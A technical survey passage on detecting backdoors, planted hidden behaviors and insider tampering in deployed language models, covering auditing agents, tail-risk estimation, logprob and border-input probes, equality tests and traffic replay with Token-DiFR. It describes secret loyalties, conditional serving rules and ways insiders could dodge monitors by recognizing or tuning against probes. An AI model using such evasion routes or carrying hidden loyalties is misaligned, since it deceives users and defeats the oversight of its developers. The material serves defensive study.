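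AI agents can search for hidden behavior more actively than a fixed list of prompts allows. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in 56 models, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts at once, and the most successful raised the rate to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and on the hardest group of models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

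One of the 14 behaviors, which closely resembles an insider's trigger, was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model that had it and 14 of 16 on another. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger models would probably do better. But the behaviors were planted with narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these may be easier to find than ones that arise in other ways.

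A third group of methods estimates how often a rare behavior occurs without waiting to see it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single answer can hide. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous questions when they asked each one once and always took the most probable words. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. To avoid taking so many samples, they push the model towards harmful answers by altering its internal activity, sample from this altered model q, and then correct for the alteration:

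$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models, respectively, give answer $x_i$, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears, it counts as p/q = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the altered model, it appears about 250 times, so the average is about 0.0001. In 500 samples from the original, it would have only about a 5% chance of appearing at all. On real models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. It could show, for example, that an insider had raised the rate of harmful answers to some question from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which a suite that asks each question once would almost certainly miss.

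Other methods estimate rare behavior across many prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) measured how likely each of several hundred test prompts was to produce dangerous information, then extrapolated the trend among the riskiest ones to much larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which variants of a math problem a model tends to fail, then samples those more heavily.

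*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme answers in stages. The method generates random prompts, keeps the ones with the most extreme answers, creates variations on those and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after three rounds 20% of the prompts reach the target level, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002. The researchers needed as few as 200 queries per model, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far they have tested the method only on excessively long or repetitive answers, and the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts rather than to real use.

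These methods need some sign of the behavior to follow. Angell and colleagues start from a given prompt, so they can't find an unknown trigger. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, which fails if the trigger never appears in the tests. The staged search works when prompts near the bad region already produce slightly worse answers. With a password there is usually no such hint, because a guess with one wrong character gets the same normal answer as one with every character wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of failure that the original model does, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse. A tester could then get a reassuringly low estimate for a model with a backdoor.

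The methods should work better on a loyalty that depends on the model's judgment of the context, because a user who almost fits the triggering context might get an answer that is slightly off. Such leaks were rare in Lamerton and Roger's models. The main models acted on the loyalty at most 2.5% of the time when the conversation only resembled the triggering situation.

### Which insider routes this catches

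Nondeterminism makes the two versions disagree more often, so small changes are harder to see, and an insider can hide a change within the tolerance. Routine updates hide changes better, because everyone expects scores to move. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that reliably predicts which questions a new version will get wrong after its predecessor got them right. Reviewers who see a few new failures after an update therefore can't reliably tell which ones, if any, an insider caused.

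| Route | Caught when | Missed when |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | Reviewers also compare the model with a clean earlier one, and the behavior appears in common contexts | The reference contains the same behavior, or the behavior needs a trigger that the suite lacks |
| Swapped weights | The new weights behave differently on topics in the suite | The difference is within the tolerance or appears only in a rare context |
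| Altered conversion | The conversion changes common behavior by more than the tolerance | The change affects only a rare context |
| Altered serving | Test requests take the same path as the targeted users' requests | The change applies only to certain customers, regions or accounts |
| Altered system prompt | The new instructions affect a topic in the suite | The instructions concern a topic or kind of user that the suite lacks |
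| Altered evidence | A separate team holds the prompts, the grader, the tolerances and the reference | The insider can edit any of these, or can read the prompts in advance |

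## Probing with sensitive inputs to see whether anything changed

A regression suite finds a hidden behavior only if one of its prompts triggers it. A developer can avoid this problem by testing whether the deployed model has changed, rather than whether it behaves well. An insider who retrains a model to favor one politician changes nearly all of its weights, so its answers about cooking or algebra shift slightly too. The tester needs an input whose output changes noticeably when the weights change, and this input need not be related to the insider's aim.

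### Sensitive samples and fragile watermarks

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud company and can afterwards only send it images and read its answers. A hash of the model from the company is no help if the company is cheating, but the customer can use their copy of the original model to work out which images would reveal a change.

Let f(W, x) be the output of a model with weights W on input x, and let Δw be the unknown change to the weights. The best input maximizes

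$$\left\| f(W + \Delta w, x) - f(W, x) \right\|^2 \approx \left\| \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\, \Delta w \right\|^2$$

where the approximation holds for small changes. The customer doesn't know Δw, so He and colleagues drop it and maximize the size of the derivative, which measures how much the output changes per unit of change in the weights:

$$v = \arg\max_x \left\| \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - v_0\| \le \epsilon$$

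The subscript F means the sum of the squares of all the derivatives. The search starts from an ordinary photo v₀ and repeatedly makes small changes to its pixels to increase this sum. It stops before the image looks odd, so that an attacker can't tell it from a normal request. The resulting image is a *sensitive sample*.

One sample may not be enough to detect a change. In the toy model that recommends supplier P or Q, the insider altered a weight that the model multiplies by u, which is 0 for everyone outside the government. A probe with u = 0 gives the same output however much that weight changes. If a neuron in a real network outputs zero for some image, testing with that image can't detect changes to the weights that multiply the neuron's output. He et al. therefore choose a set of samples that together activate as many neurons as possible.

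Fewer than ten sensitive images detected over 99% of the changes the researchers tried, even when the classifier returned only its top label. The changes included a face recognizer that misidentified anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses and a traffic sign reader that misread stop signs. But the researchers computed sensitivity only for the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of altered that layer, and a defender can't assume that every attack will.

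Later work uses the name *fragile watermark* for a set of inputs on which a model's answers should differ from the recorded ones if anyone modifies the model. Robust watermarks, which companies use to prove that they own a model, have to survive modification. In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024), Gao, Tang and colleagues made pairs of images that lie just on either side of the boundary between two labels. Whichever way the boundary moves, one of the two should get a new label. After they planted backdoors in three image classifiers, 93–99.6% of the pairs exposed the change, compared with at most 3.2% of ordinary test images. In two of the classifiers, about three-quarters of the pairs also exposed fine-tuning so slight that no ordinary image got a new label.

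These results don't carry over directly to language models, partly because a prompt consists of whole tokens and can't be changed by a fraction the way a pixel can. But a language model's output contains much more information than an image label, and the prompt needs almost no design.

### One letter and its log probabilities

The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Some APIs return these for the top 5 to 20 tokens. The researchers got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI providers. The test then works as follows:

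1. Send the prompt N times to establish a baseline, and N times again later.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. If a token is missing from one reply, fill in the lowest log probability in that reply, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability over the N baseline replies and over the N later ones, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
4. Average the absolute differences over all m tokens:

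$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Shuffle all 2N replies into two random groups many times, and compute S for each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

The last step is a *permutation test*. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "baseline" and "later" are arbitrary, and the real grouping should look like a random one. Suppose a token's log probabilities are −0.98, −1.00 and −1.02 in the baseline replies and −1.08, −1.10 and −1.12 in the later ones. There are 20 ways to split six numbers into two labeled groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with its labels swapped give a difference in means as large as 0.10, so p = 2/20 = 0.1. With three replies on each side, the p-value can't be lower than that. Ten on each side can be split in 184,756 ways, so the p-value can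 fall to about one in 92,000. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, which suits log probabilities that vary with server load.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered variants of a model. It does this by ordinary fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning (which trains a small adapter), deleting weights and adding random noise, each at a range of strengths. They applied it to five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants, and mixed their probes with other people's chat prompts to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

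The table compares the method with a quiz of 100 algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers. The AUC is the probability that a test on an altered model gives a higher score than a test on an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC over all variants | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
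| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Probing with sensitive inputs is slightly more accurate than the quiz, though the confidence intervals overlap, and it is far cheaper. The cost figures use GPT-4.1's prices and correspond to one sample per prompt each hour, so a test on ten new samples has to pool ten hours of replies. Taking all ten samples every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

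Logprob tracking was also far better at detecting small edits. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the quiz needed one in 16 to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of prompt barely mattered. Among 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, beat the shortest by only about one percentage point of AUC.

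Low-rank fine-tuning was the hardest change to detect for all three methods. A low-rank adapter can only move the weights in a limited set of directions, so it captures only part of the change that full fine-tuning would make. In the smallest model, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, while one low-rank step moved them by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. Moving the weights as far as one full step took 256 low-rank steps.

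This is worrying because an adapter is a convenient tool for an insider, but the benchmark probably overstates the problem. The benchmark's adapters learned very slowly from ordinary chats, and most would have had no visible effect on behavior. An insider who wants a model to act differently has to train the adapter harder, which moves the weights further.

### Inputs on the border between two tokens

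Many APIs don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get nearly the same sensitivity as tests that use them from text alone, with *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

At a low temperature, when two tokens have tied scores, a tiny change in either score can greatly change how often the model picks each one. The table shows how often the model picks one of the tokens before and after a change to the weights raises its score by 0.001 relative to the other's.

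| Temperature | The two tokens were tied | The token was already ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.025% | 73.11% → 73.13% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 52.5% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.0001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

The general result follows from a signal-to-noise ratio that determines how well the best possible test can do. With only two candidate tokens, it reduces to

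$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

where p is the probability of the first token and d is how fast the gap between the two scores moves as the weights change. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 while T² shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token is ahead by a gap g, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like $e^{-g/T}$, which is much faster than T² shrinks, and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues proved this for any number of tokens. A tie works for almost any change to the weights, the exception being one that moves all the tied scores equally.

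A tester can find border inputs, where the model's top answers are nearly tied, without seeing the weights. The tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that get more than one answer. Exact ties should be almost impossible in theory, but rounding and server noise make many near-ties behave like them. A developer whose servers give fully repeatable answers would find no border inputs this way, but could instead check whether the approved and deployed versions give exactly the same answers.

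Monitoring then means sending the border inputs again. After even a small change, the model usually answers a border input with the same token every time. A single input is weak evidence, because an unchanged model with an even tie between two tokens gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. Five inputs would all do so by chance only about once in 1,000 tests. Chauvin and colleagues settled on five prompts with three samples each and averaged how far the answers had shifted from 50 reference samples per prompt.

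On TinyChange variants of nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only text reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67. The AUC was 0.87 for a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

A search of 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints, using up to 2,000 prompts each. A border input for one model was barely more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so the tester has to search again after every approved update. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token wasn't visible.

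### Comparing whole answers with a reference

Other methods compare longer answers. They cost more, but they can use ordinary prompts and look beyond the first token.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the deployed model. They need only text from the deployed model, and the reference can be a trusted copy or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test asks whether answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do. Let k count the positions at which two answers have the same token, let y and y′ be reference answers, and let z and z′ be deployed ones:

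$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how much answers from the same model agree with how much answers from the reference and deployed models agree with each other. If two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two deployed answers also agree at 12, and a reference answer agrees with a deployed one at only 10, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. The result should be close to zero for identical models, and a permutation test can show whether 4 is too large to be chance.

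With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a range of quantized and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. Its main use so far has been an audit of 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them as different from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

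The test is much weaker when an API returns plain text instead of separate tokens. It then detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test did no better than chance when a provider mixed answers from two models, with 20% from a quantized model and the rest from the real one. They also asked models to identify themselves. The models usually gave the right family name, but stated their size or level of quantization correctly less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could often make them give a false identity.

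The *rank-based uniformity test* makes better use of a reference model that the tester can run. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the deployed model once and to the reference 100 times. They score every answer by how surprising it is to the reference. For each token, they look up its position in the reference's list of likely next tokens, where 1 is the likeliest, take the logarithm and average over the answer. Then they rank the deployed answer's score s among the m reference scores:

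$$r = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{s > s_j\} + U \cdot \#\{s = s_j\}\right)$$

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A rank of 0.97 means that the deployed answer was more surprising than 97 of the 100 reference answers. If the models are identical, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with 100 prompts about ten should be above 0.9. If 30 are, the deployed model is saying things that the reference would seldom say. Zhu and colleagues sort the n ranks and compare the k-th smallest, $r_{(k)}$, with (k − 0.5)/n, its place in a perfectly even spread. They then add up the squared gaps, plus a small constant, to get the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

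$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

They varied the share of answers that came from an altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over all the shares. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the average was 0.86 to 0.90, so the test usually worked even when only a minority of requests got the prompt. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions and at most 0.13 for 8-bit versions. The test also detected adapters trained on 500 examples, harmless or harmful, within the first pass through the data. Those adapters learned much faster than the ones in TinyChange, which supports the view that an adapter strong enough to change behavior is easier to detect.

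Outside auditors can use this test only on models with published weights. A developer can also use it to check its own servers when the weights are unpublished, because it has the reference model. The test is hard to recognize because the prompts are ordinary user questions, each sent to the server only once.

### What monitors have found on commercial endpoints

The logprob study sent one request an hour to each of 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. It compared each window of 24 replies with the next, and reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This strict threshold limits the false alarms that hourly testing of so many endpoints would otherwise produce.

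Monitoring revealed 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect the provider to serve exactly as the developer released them. Such models made up most of the sample, but the 33 endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI had only one suspected change between them, despite accounting for almost a quarter of the total monitoring time.

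The researchers had asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. This shows that an outside monitor can detect a change and still have no way to learn what it was, but it does not suggest tampering.

Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One occurred because the provider Together AI, according to its public changelog, redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model in January 2026.

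*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the same fixed set of prompts for all endpoints, so it needs no new search for prompts after a change. Each check takes 800 short requests. In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model, new serving software or 8-bit quantization at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. In the field, it raised an alarm in December 2025 about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

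The size of an alarm is also a poor guide to its importance, since a replaced model, a hardware repair and a missing space can all set off the same kind of alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged one provider's Mistral model every time only because the provider's API dropped the space at the start of each answer. On another endpoint in the logprob study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer.

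A developer that monitors its own servers is in a much better position, since it can compare each alarm with its record of releases and repairs and focus on those that match nothing. Hourly probes narrow down when the change happened, so the developer knows which deployments and logins to check.

### Edits to the weights and rules in the serving code

These methods work because it is hard to change a model's weights for one purpose without affecting its other behavior. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on programming examples, then tested it by having it continue Wikipedia passages. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training a model to have a secret loyalty would probably also change its answers to unrelated questions.

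A conditional rule in the serving code need not disturb anything else. Suppose an insider adds a rule that sends requests from government addresses to an altered model. Zhu and colleagues describe such routing with the formula

$$\pi_{\text{deployed}}(y \mid x) = (1 - q(x))\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + q(x)\,\pi_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x)$$

where q(x) is the probability that request x goes to the altered model. If the developer sends its probes from a test account, q is zero for every one of them, and the deployed model's answers follow exactly the same distribution as the reference's. Any test will then raise an alarm only as often as it does for an unchanged model, however many probes the developer sends. An adapter or steering vector that the server applies only to chosen customers is just as invisible.

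Probing can detect an edit to the system prompt, even if its wording is conditional. An instruction to praise a certain company whenever users ask about suppliers becomes part of the input to every conversation, so it should slightly shift the output probabilities even for the prompt "x". Probing therefore complements the regression suite, which would miss the instruction unless one of its prompts asked about suppliers. But the probe has to go through the product that adds the system prompt. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times, and xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees. If those prompts existed only in the version on X, testing xAI's API would not have detected them.

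Some weight edits change a model's answers only on particular inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor leaves every ordinary answer unchanged, and the altered weight in the toy model has no effect when u is 0. Making such a precise edit to a large language model seems much harder than ordinary fine-tuning. An insider could also fine-tune a model while penalizing any shift in its answers to known probes, which is a good reason to keep the probes secret.

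An insider with access to the serving code could also write a rule that recognizes one-token probes and answers them from a clean copy of the model or with stored log probabilities. Ordinary business decisions can prevent such probes too. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token probes there.

An outside monitor has to repeat the same prompts because it can only compare new answers with past ones. A developer can use a new prompt every time because it can get the expected probabilities from its reference model. The choice of prompt hardly affects sensitivity, so the developer can ask normal-looking questions, request answers of normal length and compare the log probabilities of the first few tokens. Checking more than the first token also helps detect changes that a one-token probe misses, such as a setting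 that makes answers end sooner.

If an insider has altered only a few servers, most probes will reach unaltered ones, and averaging the replies will dilute the difference. Unlike an outsider, the developer can probe each server directly. It still needs to send some probes through the public endpoint, because direct requests bypass the routing rules.

### Which insider routes this catches

Nondeterminism in the model's outputs limits how small an edit the probes can detect, and low-rank edits are the most likely to go undetected. Every approved update also triggers the alarm, so the developer has to record new expected answers, which will reflect anything an insider slipped into the update.

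| Route | Caught when | Missed when |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | Never, by this check | Always, because the expected answers come from the poisoned model |
| Swapped weights | The new weights come from further training or another model, and the probes reach the servers that run them | The edit is smaller than the noise, the insider tuned it against known probes, or few servers have it |
| Altered conversion | The expected answers come from a trusted conversion to the same format | The developer recorded the expected answers from the altered build |
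| Altered serving | The change applies to every request, such as a steering vector that is always on | The change applies only to certain customers or topics, or the server recognizes the probes |
| Altered system prompt | The probes go through the product that adds the prompt | The probes go to an API that doesn't add it, or only certain users get the new prompt |
| Altered evidence | A separate team chooses the probes and holds the reference | The insider can read the probes in advance or replace the expected answers |

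## Replaying real traffic through the reference model

*Traffic replay* means running recorded user requests through the reference model and comparing the results with the answers users received. For example, a rule that acts only on requests from government addresses never affects a probe from a test account, but it does affect the answers government users receive, which the developer can record. Real requests also contain contexts that nobody would think to test, including the insider's trigger if any user has set it off.

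### Scoring an answer in one pass

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which aims to detect model weights being smuggled out in ordinary answers, feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the reference model together. A language model computes scores for the next token at every position, so a single pass shows what the reference would have generated at each point in the recorded answer. If the reference wrote its own answer instead, the two texts would stop being comparable after the first mismatch. GPUs also process tokens three to five times faster in a single pass than when they generate them one at a time.

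With a few additions for tampering, the procedure is:

1. The gateway, the server that passes requests to the model, gives each request a random seed.
2. It writes the user's text, the settings, the seed, the answer, the model release and the code version to an append-only log.
3. Someone outside the serving team draws a random sample from the log.
4. An isolated server rebuilds the full prompt from the user's text and the signed system prompt and template, then adds the recorded answer.
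5. That server runs the whole text through the reference once and scores every token of the answer.
6. Security staff examine the outliers.

### Token-DiFR

An auditor who has the seed can work out what the approved model would have recommended on a given occasion. Without it, the auditor can check only whether a recorded token was plausible. In the supplier example, a single recommendation of Q would not prove that the model had been changed, because the approved model sometimes recommends Q by chance.

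Many serving programs choose tokens with the *Gumbel-Max trick*. The server draws a random number g for each candidate from a particular distribution, multiplies it by the temperature T, adds it to the model's score z, and takes the candidate with the highest total. The tokens then follow exactly the probabilities that the usual formula gives. The seed determines every g, so an auditor who has it can regenerate them. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues score the recorded token t* by how far its total falls below that of the reference's choice, $\hat t$:

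$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The score, called Token-DiFR, is zero if the two tokens are the same. It has a cap so that a few extreme values don't dominate, and any token that the sampling settings should have ruled out gets the maximum.

Suppose a model chooses between suppliers P, Q and R with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1. It recommends Q 24.5% of the time. An insider's adapter raises Q's score to 4 for government users, and Q's share rises to 86.7%. One government user's request might look like this:

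| Supplier | Reference's score | Random number from the seed | Reference's total | Altered model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Q | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| R | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The deployed model told the user to choose Q, but the reference model would have chosen P. The score is 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6, far more than rounding usually causes. On other requests, the random numbers favor Q enough that both models choose it, and the score is zero. The two models disagree on about 62% of government requests (86.7% − 24.5%).

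The gateway should assign the seed, because an insider who controlled it could try seeds until one made the approved model choose Q. This would take about four attempts on average.

Tests of Token-DiFR covered three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with roughly a million tokens for most configurations. In most of the honest setups, over 98% of tokens matched the reference model's choice. The method distinguished a 4-bit version from the full-precision model with an AUC above 0.999 using 300 tokens, about the length of one answer. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect the subtler change of storing the model's working memory in 8 bits.

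It did worse when the auditor had to accept answers from several kinds of machine. The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with the reference running on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The last column excludes tokens that the sampling settings ruled out.

| Source of the answers | Tokens that matched | Score exceeded by one token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip and software | 99.9% | 0.01 |
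| Four H200s sharing the work | 98% | 0.72 |
| One older A100 GPU | 97% | 4.02 |
| Different serving program | 95% | 5.24 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 3.07 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 6.70 |

The highest scores from an honest A100 were larger than those from a 4-bit model, so an auditor looking for single suspicious tokens would mostly flag honest tokens from older hardware. With the honest setups pooled, Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. On matching hardware, it could do so with a few thousand.

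The seed also protects against an attacker who adjusts the model to look normal. The researchers lowered the temperature of the altered models until their answers had the same average surprise under the reference model as answers from the unaltered model. A test based on average surprise then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

Replay can also reveal an altered system prompt if the auditor uses the signed prompt. In a check of five public providers of a Llama model, two had high scores partly because they used an old chat template with an older system prompt. The check used temperature zero, which means an auditor needs no seed, but a cheating provider can recognize the test.

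### When the approved build is itself 4-bit

Token-DiFR treats any difference from the reference model as a deviation, including one caused by approved quantization. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested it against an attack by Egashira and colleagues in which a model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once quantized. A release review that tests only the full-precision checkpoint would miss the malicious behavior. Token-DiFR flagged the malicious models, but with a full-precision reference it also flagged benign 4-bit models.

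Comparing each 4-bit model with a clean 4-bit baseline removed the false alarms, and the test still flagged every malicious model. The experiments covered three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of attack, including one that made the model write vulnerable code. A developer should therefore make the approved converted build from clean weights on a trusted machine and replay traffic through that build.

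### Checking internal activity

Most tokens match even when the model has changed, and a matching token gives no direct evidence. *Activation-DiFR*, from the same researchers, compares the model's internal numbers instead. At each position the model holds a vector h of several thousand numbers, too many to log. The server multiplies it by a random matrix P, which the auditor also has, and stores the much shorter result. The auditor recomputes the vector as $\hat h$ and measures the distance

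$$d = \| Ph - P\hat h \|$$

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a short fingerprint of 2 to 32 numbers is enough to show that the full vectors differ. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it works without the seed.

Matching fingerprints show that the approved model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. An insider could add a program that changes "P" to "Q" in a finished answer, runs the approved model over the edited text and logs the resulting fingerprints. These would match because the approved model did produce them. The trick doesn't help a provider that uses a cheaper model to save money, since it would still have to run the expensive one, but an insider isn't trying to save computing power. Token-DiFR would catch the edit whenever sampling with the seed would have produced "P", so the researchers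 recommend using both methods where assurance matters most.

### Why an average hides a rare behavior

Suppose a service answers 10 million requests a day, with 500 tokens in each answer, and an implanted behavior appears in one request per million. The day's 5 billion tokens would then include ten altered answers. If each contained 20 tokens with a score of 3, they would raise the day's average score by about 0.0000001, compared with an average of 0.02 for the honest A100 in the table.

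Giving more weight to high scores helps detect faults that are spread thinly across all traffic. *DiFR* simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked one of the two likeliest candidates at random. In the 30-billion-parameter model, averaging the scores did not detect it, but setting every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. However, a bug that affects 1% of tokens appears in almost every answer. To find one altered answer in a million, the auditor has to score each answer separately and look at its highest-scoring tokens.

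An altered answer may contain only one outlier token. If the altered model recommends Q and then praises it for a paragraph, the reference model would probably also praise Q after the same opening, so the later tokens look normal. Answers from an unaltered model also contain outliers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model got the most suspicious score possible. At that rate, 39% of unaltered 500-token answers would contain at least one such token.

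That paper reduces the problem by treating an outlier as less serious if the token was among the model's most likely candidates. This makes sense for catching data theft, because a choice among a few likely tokens can carry little stolen data. It is the wrong rule for catching tampering, because the insider will usually choose a plausible word, such as the name of a rival supplier.

Matching hardware helps more. On an identical machine, about 0.01% of honest tokens were ones that the sampling settings should have excluded, and about 0.001% of the rest scored above 2.4. If the service replays 100,000 answers a day, it would find roughly 5,500 outliers, too many for staff to read but few enough to recompute exactly from the logged batch sizes. Honest outliers should then match bit for bit, so staff would review only the few that don't. The threshold would still miss most of the altered recommendations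 in the supplier example. About 62% of them differ from the reference's choice, but only about 8% would score above 2.4.

### How long the first hit takes

If a service handles n requests a day, a behavior appears in a fraction q of them, and the auditor replays a fraction s, the expected number of altered answers replayed each day is

$$\lambda = n q s = 10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.01 = 0.1$$

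The first one arrives after 1/λ, or ten days, on average. A 95% chance takes about 3/λ, or 30 days.

| Share of traffic replayed | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance | Altered answers sent during the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 days | 300 days | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10 days | 30 days | 100 |
| 10% | 1 day | 3 days | 10 |
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 7 hours | 1 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every altered answer. If only 62% of them differ from the reference's choice, the average wait at 1% rises to 16 days. If the auditor examines only scores above 2.4, the wait rises to about four months.

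The auditor can shorten the wait by choosing requests from the groups an insider is most likely to target. If government users send 1% of requests, replaying all of theirs takes as much compute as replaying a random 1% of all traffic, and it would include all ten altered answers on the first day. An insider who learns which groups the auditor favors will target a different one, so the auditor should also replay a random sample of all traffic. The auditor can also favor conversations in which the user's sentiment worsened, which OpenAI reports on its alignment blog were about twice as likely to contain violations of its written rules for model behavior.

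The auditor should also group scores by account, region, server and topic. An insider might alter every answer to one user, or the first token of many users' answers, or everything from one GPU, and no single way of combining scores suits all of these.

### Who chooses the sample

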